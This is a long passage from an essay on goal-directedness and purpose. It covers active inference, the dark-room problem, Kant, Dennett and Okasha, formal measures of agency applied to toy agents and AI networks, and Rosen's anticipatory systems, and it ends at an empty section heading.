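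The lizard can reduce the second term to 0 by working out that it is in the shade. But cool skin still has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. If the lizard walks into the sun and warms up, its surprise falls to −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats.

The lizard could also revise the model. After enough cool mornings it might learn that cool skin is normal, and if the probability of cool skin rose to 0.9, the lizard could lie in the shade with a surprise of only 0.11. The theory therefore needs some expectations that hardly change with evidence to explain why a lizard looks for the sun. Natural selection could have fixed them, since lizards that got used to the cold would have left fewer young.

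### Moving without a motor command

The theory applies most neatly to movement. According to active inference, when a person reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations that would come from the muscles and joints if the hand were already on it, and reflexes in the spinal cord make the prediction true. On a more familiar account, the brain works out which muscles to contract and sends them commands.

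For example, suppose the elbow is at 90° and the brain predicts the feeling of an elbow at 60°. The reflexes respond to the 30° difference by contracting the muscles that reduce it. If they remove half of the remaining difference every tenth of a second, the elbow moves to 75°, then 67.5°, then about 64°, and the correction shrinks as the elbow approaches 60°. If someone knocks the arm back, the difference grows and the reflexes respond again. This is consistent with the 1943 paper's example of a man who chose to drink a glass of water but did not choose each muscle contraction.

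However, the prediction is false when the brain makes it, and signals from the arm show this. To explain why the brain does not simply correct the prediction, defenders of the theory appeal to precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence. Suppose the prediction has weight *w* and the evidence has weight 1 − *w*, so the brain's estimate of the angle is 60*w* + 90(1 − *w*). If *w* is 0.1, the estimate is 87°, and the prediction acts like a belief that the brain revises to fit the evidence. If *w* is 0.9, the estimate is 63°, and the prediction acts like a goal because the arm moves to match the estimate.

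The main argument for doing without goals is that brains presumably need predictions anyway, in order to perceive, and a second kind of state seems unnecessary if a change of weight can turn a prediction into something that moves an arm. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write in *Controlled Optimism* that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". In their example, a child thinks of herself as brilliant at maths and works to live up to it. When she finds she is not that good, she lowers her expectation, and what had been a goal becomes a belief.

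Van de Cruys and his co-authors also think their theory explains something that ordinary talk of goals does not. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable is not very informative. Van de Cruys and his co-authors would explain how a person came to expect so confidently that she would give, perhaps because she had given before or had taken over her parents' expectations. On their account, a hunger striker's political expectation temporarily outweighs the body's expectation of food.

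### Scoring a plan

A reflex corrects an error that exists now. To choose between a rock and a burrow, the lizard has to compare errors that it has not yet made, and for this the theory uses expected free energy. Planners choose the course of action, or policy, for which it is lowest. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) is:

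*G*(*π*) = *D*[*Q*(*s* | *π*) ‖ *C*(*s*)] + Σ *Q*(*s* | *π*) *H*[*P*(*o* | *s*)]

The policy is *π*, and *Q*(*s* | *π*) is the probability, according to the lizard's model, that it will end up in state *s* if it follows that policy. *C*(*s*) is the probability that the lizard gives to *s* in advance, whatever policy it follows. These fixed probabilities are called prior preferences. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. In the second term, *P*(*o* | *s*) is the probability of sensing *o* in state *s*, and *H* measures how uncertain the sensation would be even if the lizard knew the state. Σ adds up this uncertainty over all the states, each weighted by its probability, and the total is called ambiguity.

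Suppose there are only two states, warm and cold, and *C* gives warmth a probability of 0.9. The rock is warm with a probability of 0.8. Its risk is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.04 nats.

The burrow is warm with a probability of only 0.3, and its risk is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.330 + 1.362 ≈ 1.03 nats.

So the lizard goes to the rock, as it would if it wanted to be warm. But the formula does not always agree with a simple wish for warmth:

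| Probability of warmth under the policy | Risk in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 |

A place that is certain to be warm has a higher risk than the rock, because the lizard expects to be cold a tenth of the time. An animal that just wanted warmth would choose the certain place. A modeller can make the lizard choose it too by raising the preferred probability of warmth from 0.9 to 0.999, but then the number measures how much the lizard cares about warmth, not how often lizards are warm.

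Ambiguity can change the choice too. If gusts of wind on the rock made the lizard's skin feel warm or cool equally often, whatever the rock's temperature, the ambiguity would be ln 2, or 0.69, and the rock's total would be 0.74. A sheltered ledge that is warm with a probability of 0.6, where skin always feels as warm as the ledge is, has a risk of 0.31 and no ambiguity, so the lizard would choose the ledge. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) uses a version with a third term, novelty, which lowers the score of a policy from which the system expects to learn how its world works. The theory can therefore explain both curiosity and the search for warmth with one formula.

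### How far ahead a system plans

Almost anything that settles into a regular state can be described as reducing free energy, including a cup of tea that cools to room temperature. Beni and Friston accept that the tea has a goal in a very thin sense. To distinguish the tea from a woman who adds cold milk because she expects it to scald her, they propose measuring the temporal depth of the generative model, meaning how far it extends into the past and the future.

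Beni and Friston reserve "agentic" teleology for systems that model the consequences of their own possible actions, and so reduce expected free energy as well as present free energy. A woman deciding whether to add milk to her hot tea is such a system, because her behaviour depends on what she thinks would happen if she added it and if she did not. The tea is not, because the rate at which it cools depends only on how much hotter it is than the room at that moment.

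They put natural selection in the same grade as the tea, because selection works on variants that already exist and compete, and does not compare what would happen under variants that nobody has yet produced. They also rank single cells below planners, even though a cell can be part of a complicated hierarchy. A bacterium that keeps swimming while food gets more concentrated would have agentic teleology only if it also compared the likely results of swimming on and of turning. They put animals that foresee the results of their actions in the highest grade, with people.

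Beni and Friston take their inspiration from Mayr, but their proposal differs from his view. For Mayr, running a program was enough, so the tree that stops growing as the days shorten could count. On Beni and Friston's proposal, the tree counts only if it has a model of what would happen if it kept growing. Some animal behaviour would also drop to a lower grade. For example, a rat that presses a lever out of habit, after it has stopped wanting the food, is not working out the consequences of pressing.

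"Temporal depth" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because the length of the forecast has little to do with the grade. The greenhouse's forecasting controller forecasts an hour ahead, and a weather computer can forecast days ahead, but neither compares what would follow from its different possible actions. A tennis player returning a serve may plan less than a second ahead, but she is in a higher grade because her model includes her own actions.

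Planning also comes in more degrees than the proposal mentions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* points out that the standard formula scores fixed sequences of actions. A lizard using it could compare "rock, then ledge" with "ledge, then rock", but it could not plan to go to the rock and move to the ledge only if clouds came over. That would require it to represent how its later choices would depend on what it found.

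Beni and Friston's account avoids backward causation because the agent's beliefs about the future exist before it acts, just as the runner's idea of health existed before the run.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

If animals act to avoid surprise, it is puzzling that they don't all find a dark, quiet place and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. This is the dark-room problem, and hunger does not obviously solve it. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says that someone in the dark could predict hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

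Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model. If a person's model gives a day of total darkness a probability of 0.01, its surprise is 4.6 nats. For a cave animal whose model gives it 0.95, the surprise is 0.05 nats. So the person leaves and the cave animal stays, even though the room is equally dark and monotonous for both.

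Thornton, as the theorist, worries that this reply would fit any behaviour. He imagines robots that film football matches and reduce surprise, but assign probabilities differently. One expects every part of an image to have a texture. A plain pink patch surprises it, so it wanders off to a back room and ends up looking at a tartan flag. Another understands football, recognises the pink patch as an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Both reduce surprise, so the principle alone is not enough to predict what a robot will do.

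Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model suits its surroundings. He accepts that it is tautological to say that dark-room animals exist only where they can exist, and compares this to the tautology in "survival of the fittest". Clark, as the philosopher, is only partly satisfied, because many different animals live successfully in the same woodland.

Sun and Firestone raise the same worry about explanations of human behaviour. If we can say that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, we can also say that people dance because they predict that they won't keep still. Sun and Firestone compare such explanations to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as an explanation that would fit anything.

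Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that people make optimistic predictions, such as having enough sugar in their blood even during a famine, and that these predictions lead them to leave the dark room. They add that the theory is testable, because once a scientist has specified an animal's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else it does should follow. In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine the room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. They also argue that a feast is an optimistic prediction only for someone who wants one, while an ascetic's might be a day alone. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which is sympathetic to active inference and has its own account of optimism, also objects to using the word this way, since an animal that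 belongs in the dark would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to sit there.

The 2012 reply shows that the theory doesn't require people to stay in dark rooms. But the theory explains why they leave only if we can find out what they expect without inferring it from what they do. This is sometimes possible. Van de Cruys and his co-authors cite placebo experiments in which changing how confidently people expected pain relief also changed the size of the placebo effect. A similar experiment for dancing is harder to think of, and without one, saying that a dancer expects not to keep still adds nothing to the fact that she dances.

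### Has the goal gone, or only moved?

The lizard looks for the sun because it expects to be warm, and it keeps expecting this even after a hundred cool mornings. An obvious objection is that people ordinarily call this wanting to be warm, and that the theory has only renamed it.

Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that attempts to solve the dark-room problem with predictions alone either do not fit the evidence or need more computation than is feasible. Sun and Firestone illustrate one of his objections with thirst. Suppose a woman drinks because she has an unshakeable prediction that she drinks when she is thirsty. If she learns that the water is contaminated, she does not drink it, so the prediction was not unshakeable. The prediction might include exceptions for bad water, religious fasts and hunger strikes, but then their origin needs explaining. A much simpler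 explanation is that her beliefs about thirst have not changed and she no longer wants this water.

Yon and colleagues object that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire at once. In the elbow example, the weights on the prediction and the evidence add up to 1. When the weight on the prediction is high enough to move the arm, the brain estimates that the arm is at 63° while it is at 90°. Yet people can reach for a cup, notice that something has pushed their arm off course, and correct the movement. They seem to know where the hand is while they are trying to move it elsewhere. In 2026 *Active inference and speech motor control* raised the same difficulty about speaking. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but doubt that this is true of every level.

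People can also predict what they are trying to prevent. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and therefore asks friends to keep an eye on him. If predictions made themselves true, his prediction should make him drink more. A defender can say that only certain predictions drive action. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024), for instance, calls the predictions that have priority "first priors" and uses them to explain desire. This is a reasonable answer to the case of the drinker, but it concedes that predicting something is not enough to make it a goal, and whatever gives a prediction priority must now explain what desire was supposed to explain.

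*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, shows that the theory has two versions and that the objection affects them differently. The older version relies on optimistic predictions that resist revision, and is an attempt to do without desires. The newer version uses expected free energy, and stores what the system has learned about the world separately from the outcomes the system prefers. The paper gives the example of an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. The agent learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. The paper concludes that this agent has beliefs and desires in the ordinary philosophical sense, whatever the theory calls them.

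Friston's collaborators sometimes resist this by saying that a preference is a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. But Junker and colleagues point out that a "belief" in this theory is any set of probabilities, so calling a preference a belief leaves open what the probabilities are for. Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed a lever less once they had come to dislike the food it delivered, which suggests that the two kinds of state are separate in real animals as well.

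The best way to find the goal is to remove the preferences from the formula and see what is left. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats having no preference as "liking whatever we predict will happen", which makes the risk 0 for every policy. The lizard then has no reason to choose the warm rock over the cold burrow. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a system without preferences acts only to gain information. If the preferences are restored with the numbers swapped, so that *C* gives cold a probability of 0.9, the lizard makes the same predictions about the rock and the burrow as before but goes to the burrow.

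So a system that plans in this way still has a represented goal, in *C*. The probabilities in *C* stand for warmth, and they guide the lizard to warm places because they stand for warmth, which is what it takes to be a represented goal. The planning research of 2026 has not changed this. The formula in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* still compares the states that a plan would bring about with a separate set of preferred states. Active inference does remove some things that other theories need, such as a separate motor command and a separate scale of reward, and it explains the search for information and warmth together. But someone who thinks that every goal must be represented could accept nearly all of it.

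Yon and colleagues mention the claim that any living thing, "whether brain, bacterium or birch tree", behaves as though it had a predictive model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the underlying theory as one on which living systems behave *as if* they planned to minimize expected free energy. A biologist can look for the day length at which a birch stops growing, but that threshold doesn't show that the birch also predicts being alive in spring or prefers it. If it does neither, active inference has not found a goal in the tree or removed one from it.

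## Purpose as a way of describing a system

On the fifth position, a system has a goal if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has one, and nobody needs to find the goal inside it. Someone who says that a birch behaves as if it planned for the spring is not yet claiming that it plans, but on this position there may be nothing more to find out about whether it does.

### Kant's natural purposes

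In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant observed that a tree is in a sense its own cause. It comes from a tree of the same species, it builds itself from materials it takes in, and its parts maintain one another. The leaves, for example, feed the trunk that holds them up. The parts of a watch also work together, but none of them makes or repairs another. Kant called things like the tree natural purposes, and theories of closure start from much the same observation.

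He thought that people could not understand such a thing through mechanics alone. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning, mechanical causes work from the parts to the whole, whereas in an organism the whole also seems to determine the parts. We can understand this only by analogy with design, in the way that an architect's idea of the finished house determines where each beam goes.

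Kant held that purpose in nature is a "regulative" idea, which guides research, and not a "constitutive" one, which would describe what organisms really are. He therefore did not conclude that somebody designed the tree. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar organ in a fish should ask what it is for, because the question may lead her to a discovery even if nobody designed the organ for a purpose.

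Kant thought we had to judge organisms this way. He considered it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass without appealing to intentions. Darwin's theory makes Kant's claim much harder to defend, but someone can reject the claim and still think purposes belong to our descriptions of organisms.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known modern version of this view. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and work out its next move from its circuits and the laws of physics. She could take the design stance and rely on what its programmers designed it to do. In practice, she takes the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, so she expects it to take her queen if she leaves the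 queen undefended. According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour, and nothing more is required.

There is a good case for this view. We learn what our friends want by watching and listening to them, without examining their brains. The view also avoids the problem raised by the successor learner, where two people could know every number in the system and still disagree about whether the pellet was its goal. For Dennett, no disagreement remains once they agree on how well each description predicts the learner.

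Daniel Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A ladder's centre of gravity is not one of its physical parts, but an engineer who knows where it is can predict when the ladder will tip over.

In 1981 Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict everything on earth from the movements of particles. A woman answers the phone, and her husband says he is on his way home with his boss and will pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict the same thing, but only by an enormous calculation. Unlike the human listener, it does not know that the husband intends to come home, so it cannot see why the car would still have arrived if the usual road had been closed.

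One obvious objection is that the husband's goal now depends on who is watching him, since the 1943 paper counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed it. File compression shows how this works for pictures, because the space it saves does not depend on who is looking at them. An illustration on the website Geometry Matters has six images of a checkerboard with increasing random noise, each of which takes up 65 kilobytes if a computer stores every dot. After compression, the clean checkerboard takes up 1 kilobyte and the next four take up 19, 30, 46 and 58. The noisiest still takes up 65, because it has no regularity left for the program to use.

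If goals are patterns like this, people can be wrong about them. A gardener might say that a tree knows winter is coming and wants to survive it. That description works well enough in the tree's native forest, but it would lead the gardener to expect southern seedlings planted in the north to stop growing before the earlier frost, and they don't. The rule that the tree stops growing at a certain day length is just as short and predicts both cases correctly, so the gardener doesn't need to attribute a goal to the tree.

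Two descriptions may predict equally well. In a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett accepts that no deeper fact would then decide between them, though he thinks such a tie is very unlikely. This conclusion is hard to accept about Scheffler's cat and harder to accept about oneself.

### Okasha's three answers

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are factual, projections of a human habit of thought onto nature, or useful heuristics. He gives a different answer for each of three areas of biology.

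He first considers the old debate about which processes are goal-directed, in which writers grouped developing tadpoles with migrating birds and engines. As in his discussion of Mayr's programs, he suspects that we are projecting purpose onto the processes unless they share a representation of their goal. They may belong together only because they all give us the same impression. A biologist can learn how a salamander regrows a leg without learning anything about how a salmon finds its stream, and psychologists have found that from an early age people see purposes where there are none.

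Okasha is more confident about animal behaviour. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and they adjust the performance to the predator's position and movements. He thinks that some animals probably do have goals in the full sense, since people do and other animals are related to us. He allows that Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real goals from "as if" ones, but points out that clear cases can still exist on both sides.

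The third area is evolutionary biology. Biologists say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. No bee wants this, but Okasha defends describing an animal as if it had one overall goal, because most of its traits contribute to a single end, its survival and reproduction. The description misleads when traits do not contribute to that end. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This behaviour serves the parasite, which needs to get into the sheep, so a biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve would not understand it.

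Describing the bee as an agent is useful because its traits mostly work together, and that is a fact about bees. So this answer does not really fit the choice between fact and heuristic. Dennett would say much the same about every goal.

### Agent or device?

If having a goal depends on how well describing a system as having one predicts its behaviour, then it should be measurable. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two hypotheses about a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis is that each move depends only on the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes.

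They give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half, then calculate how probable the observed path is under each hypothesis. The table gives the negative logarithm of the path's probability in nats, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
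| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The path of the triangle that goes straight to a balloon favors the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by 6.85 nats, or odds of more than 900 to 1. The slow triangle also counts as an agent, because its balloon is hard to reach by accident. Another triangle sets off for one balloon and then turns to another. The device hypothesis fits that path better than the agent hypothesis does, unless the agent hypothesis allows for changes of mind.

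The comparison only shows which of the two hypotheses predicts the path better. For the random path, it gives the device a probability of 92 per cent, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have given a log loss of 138.6 nats, lower than under either hypothesis. The result also depends on which goals are on the list. A woman running laps of a park for her health would look like a device, because she is not heading for a balloon.

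Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as short as the goal-based one, "keep the room near the set temperature". They also mention the network in the Go program AlphaGo that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a very long list of numbers, but the goal-based description, "it wants to win", is short.

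### What if actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it is not trying to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method which looks only at what a system does could mistake the rock for an agent. They propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition because it would not change if someone made the pipe wider.

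In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now the experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. Choosing right now gives a chance of 0.3 and choosing left gives 0.7. If the mouse has a chance to learn about the change and starts choosing left, it is an agent. A further test shows that it cares about the cheese and not about where it stands. If its position no longer made any difference to whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice.

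Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent is close to Dickinson's requirement that a goal-directed action depend on whether it causes the outcome. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooling machine, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the finished system no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. By the same reasoning, a tree is not an agent, but the tree together with the natural selection that shaped it might be.

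### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no test with a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start from a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. The better one can predict a choice by assuming that it optimises this function, the more goal-directed the choice is with respect to the function.

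Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half of the time, and turns one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The hypothesis should not assume that the mouse is perfect, so it covers every level of skill. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that would do that well, in order to assume as little as possible about the mouse. The probability of turning towards the cheese is then

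*p* = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The score uses whichever β predicts the mouse best. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to the mouse's actual choices, minus the logarithm of ½, which is what tossing a coin would achieve.

For a mouse that turns to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is 0.69, which makes *p* equal to 0.8. The score is

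0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

| Mouse | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns towards the cheese | Infinite | 0.69 |
| Turns towards it 80 per cent of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Turns at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns away from the cheese | Minus infinite | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because supposing that it wants cheese does not help predict its behaviour. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as much as the one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because a mouse is unlikely to do either by accident, and they note that it would be easy to give mice that avoid the cheese a negative score.

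An observer who does not know the utility function can choose a variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, try every utility function that depends on it, and take the highest score. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each choice adds evidence. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues on a small grid with a cliff, the best possible route to the goal scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares wide. An easier goal gives a lower score because more routes reach it by luck.

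The score measures evidence of a goal, not how strongly a system wants something. A low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong variable. A high score can also be uninformative, because any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model for producing the text it produces would tell us little.

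### The missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse with no cheese to find. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible, and the definition seems to count it as a cheese-seeker.

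MacDermott and colleagues already answer this in the original paper, where they prove that a system scores 0 for any utility its choices cannot affect. Without cheese, every mouse therefore scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all mice are then equally goal-directed, but that is not a problem if none of them is goal-directed at all. The example does raise a different problem, that of Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. A hungry mouse searching for absent cheese also scores 0, though it surely has a goal. To detect that goal, an observer would have to test the mouse in a grid with cheese.

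In the next example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the proof covers this case depends on how one describes it. If the utility depends only on falling into the black hole, the reasoning in the proof applies. Every way of choosing gives the same utility, so the prediction can only be random behaviour, and the score is 0. But if the utility depends on which square the mouse crosses on the way, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.69. The objection is partly right, because the score depends on how finely the observer divides up the outcomes.

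The same problem arises with ordinary goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. As with the torpedo, further trials, such as offering the mouse bread, can rule out some of these goals, but the measure includes no rule for when to stop dividing a goal into finer ones.

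They also prove that if a mouse's choices are connected with its weight next week only through the cheese it eats today, the mouse must score at least as high for eating the cheese as for its weight next week. An observer can therefore find signs of a long-term goal by looking at a nearer one, but cannot conclude from the scores that the mouse wants the cheese only for the sake of its weight.

The original paper has no answer to the last objection. The measure needs a diagram in which causes run in one direction, but if two mice smell the same cheese and each decides where to go partly by watching the other, their decisions depend on each other. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the amount of calculation grows exponentially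 with the number of decisions. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose can handle several agents, but it merges two that share the same utility, so it might count a pair of cooperating mice as one agent.

These are serious limits, but they do not show that the measure is subjective. A car's speed depends on whether one measures it against the road or another car, yet everyone who makes the same choice gets the same answer. Likewise, two people who agree on the variables, the utility function and the mouse's surroundings will calculate the same score. The comparison between agents and devices is more subjective, because it also depends on how probable the observer initially thought each hypothesis was.

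A newer measure distinguishes not pursuing a goal from being unable to reach it. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tested language models on the separate abilities that a task required, then calculated how well each model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Most models did worse than that, and encouraging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle the black hole and a stone that cannot move towards cheese. They propose instead to stop looking for particular goals and watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

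### Looking for goals inside

Other researchers have tried to find goals in a system's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard report that Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) trained a second program, called a probe, to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. For their examples, Xu and Rivera assumed that networks given feedback rarely during training would be more goal-directed than networks given it often.

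Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can work in general, because systems may pursue the same goal in quite different ways. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it only knows that it is looking for something yellow. To test their doubts, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks and gave a probe the networks' raw weights. The probe did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

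This result is weaker than it looks. Sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal. The weights also fully determine what a network does, so if running it on some examples reveals which task it learned, the weights must contain that information, even if that probe could not extract it.

In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues had more success searching for a represented goal, in a network that moved a simulated mouse through a maze containing cheese. During training the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven groups of values inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By altering these values, they could partly redirect the mouse to a square they chose. This is much better evidence of a represented goal than a high score, because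 it shows that a state which tracked the cheese also helped guide the mouse to it.

### Scoring the greenhouse

In the greenhouse example, suppose the evenings that start at 16, 17 and 20 °C are equally common, and each controller can switch the heater on 40 minutes before sunset, 20 minutes before sunset, or 40 minutes after it. The utility is 1 if the heat arrives just as the air reaches 15 °C, and 0 otherwise. The forecasting controller chooses correctly every time and scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats an evening. The light sensor always chooses 20 minutes before sunset, which is right one evening in three. Choosing at random would be right just as often, so the light sensor scores 0.

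If every evening started at 17 °C, the light sensor and the forecasting controller would both score 1.10, so the measure can distinguish them only if the evenings vary enough. Under this measure, the light sensor can also have a goal of its own. If the utility is 1 whenever the heat arrives 40 minutes after sunset, whatever the temperature, the light sensor scores 1.10 on all three evenings and the forecasting controller scores 0.

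But the measure uses only behaviour, so it has not detected the stored value of 15 °C. Suppose a third controller has a thermometer, a clock and a printed list of the right switch-on time for each starting temperature. It makes no forecast and stores no target, but it scores exactly as well as the forecasting controller. The comparison between agents and devices also uses only behaviour, so it can't separate these two controllers either.

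Kenton and colleagues propose a test that classifies the three systems differently. If someone rewires the heater to cool the air, the forecasting controller will still switch it on when the forecast falls to 15 °C. By this test, the controller is not an agent, although it has the best claim of the three to a represented goal. The learner that stores only values would eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer brought food, so it is an agent if its learning counts as part of the system, even though nothing that makes it press the lever represents the food.

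The grower can tell the forecasting controller from the printed list by changing what is inside them, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. If she changes the stored 15 to 18, the forecasting controller starts keeping the greenhouse at 18 °C. To get the same result from the list, she would have to rewrite every entry. A follower of Dennett could accept this result as one more pattern to predict. But the pattern is in how the system responds to changes in its inner states, so he would need to know what those states were before he could find it. He could still say that both controllers have the goal of 15 °C and that only the forecasting controller represents it.

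## Does anticipation require an internal model?

The forecasting controller and the printed list switch the heater on at the same times, but only the controller calculates how cold the air will be in an hour. Robert Rosen thought a system counts as anticipatory only if it contains something that makes such forecasts. Stepp and Turvey (2009) argue in *On strong anticipation* that a system can anticipate events without such a component. Much of the disagreement depends on the minimum something must do to count as a model.

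### Rosen's definition

Rosen (2012), in *Anticipatory Systems*, a book he wrote in 1979 and first published in 1985, starts from the problem of backward causation. Strictly speaking, a system anticipates only if its present changes depend on the future, and scientists had refused to study such systems for that reason. But a system can contain a model of its surroundings and act now on what the model predicts. Rosen therefore defined an anticipatory system as one "containing a predictive model of itself and/or of its environment", which changes its state in accordance with the model's predictions about a later time. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, writes this as

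*S*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*S*(*t*), *S*\*(*t* + 1))

Here *S*(*t*) is the system's present state and *S*\*(*t* + 1) is its prediction of its next state. Both exist at time *t*, which avoids backward causation.

Rosen also described the modelling relation, which holds when one thing is a model of another. Suppose the greenhouse air cools from 18 °C to 15 °C in an hour. The controller's thermometer turns the present temperature into the number 18, its computer subtracts 3, and the controller treats the result as the temperature an hour from now. The calculation models the cooling if its result matches the temperature the air reaches.

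The model must also run faster than the thing it models. The computer simulates the greenhouse's cooling to 15 °C in a fraction of a second. A second greenhouse that cooled in step with the first would match it perfectly but be useless as a forecast, because it would reach 15 °C at the same moment.

This seems to exclude anything as simple as the light-wired heater, but Rosen found models even among molecules. In one of his examples, a cell turns substance A into B, B into C and C into D, and A also activates the enzyme that turns C into D. When more A comes in, the enzyme becomes more active before the extra C forms, so C does not pile up. Rosen counted the amount of A as a prediction of the later amount of C.

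By that standard the heater probably has a model too, since dim light is a sign of later cold much as A is a sign of later C. But then almost anything that responds to a reliable sign has a model, and we learn little about how a system works from knowing that it meets Rosen's requirement. If a model must do more, such as produce different forecasts for evenings that start at different temperatures, then the heater anticipates the cold without one.

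### Weak and strong anticipation

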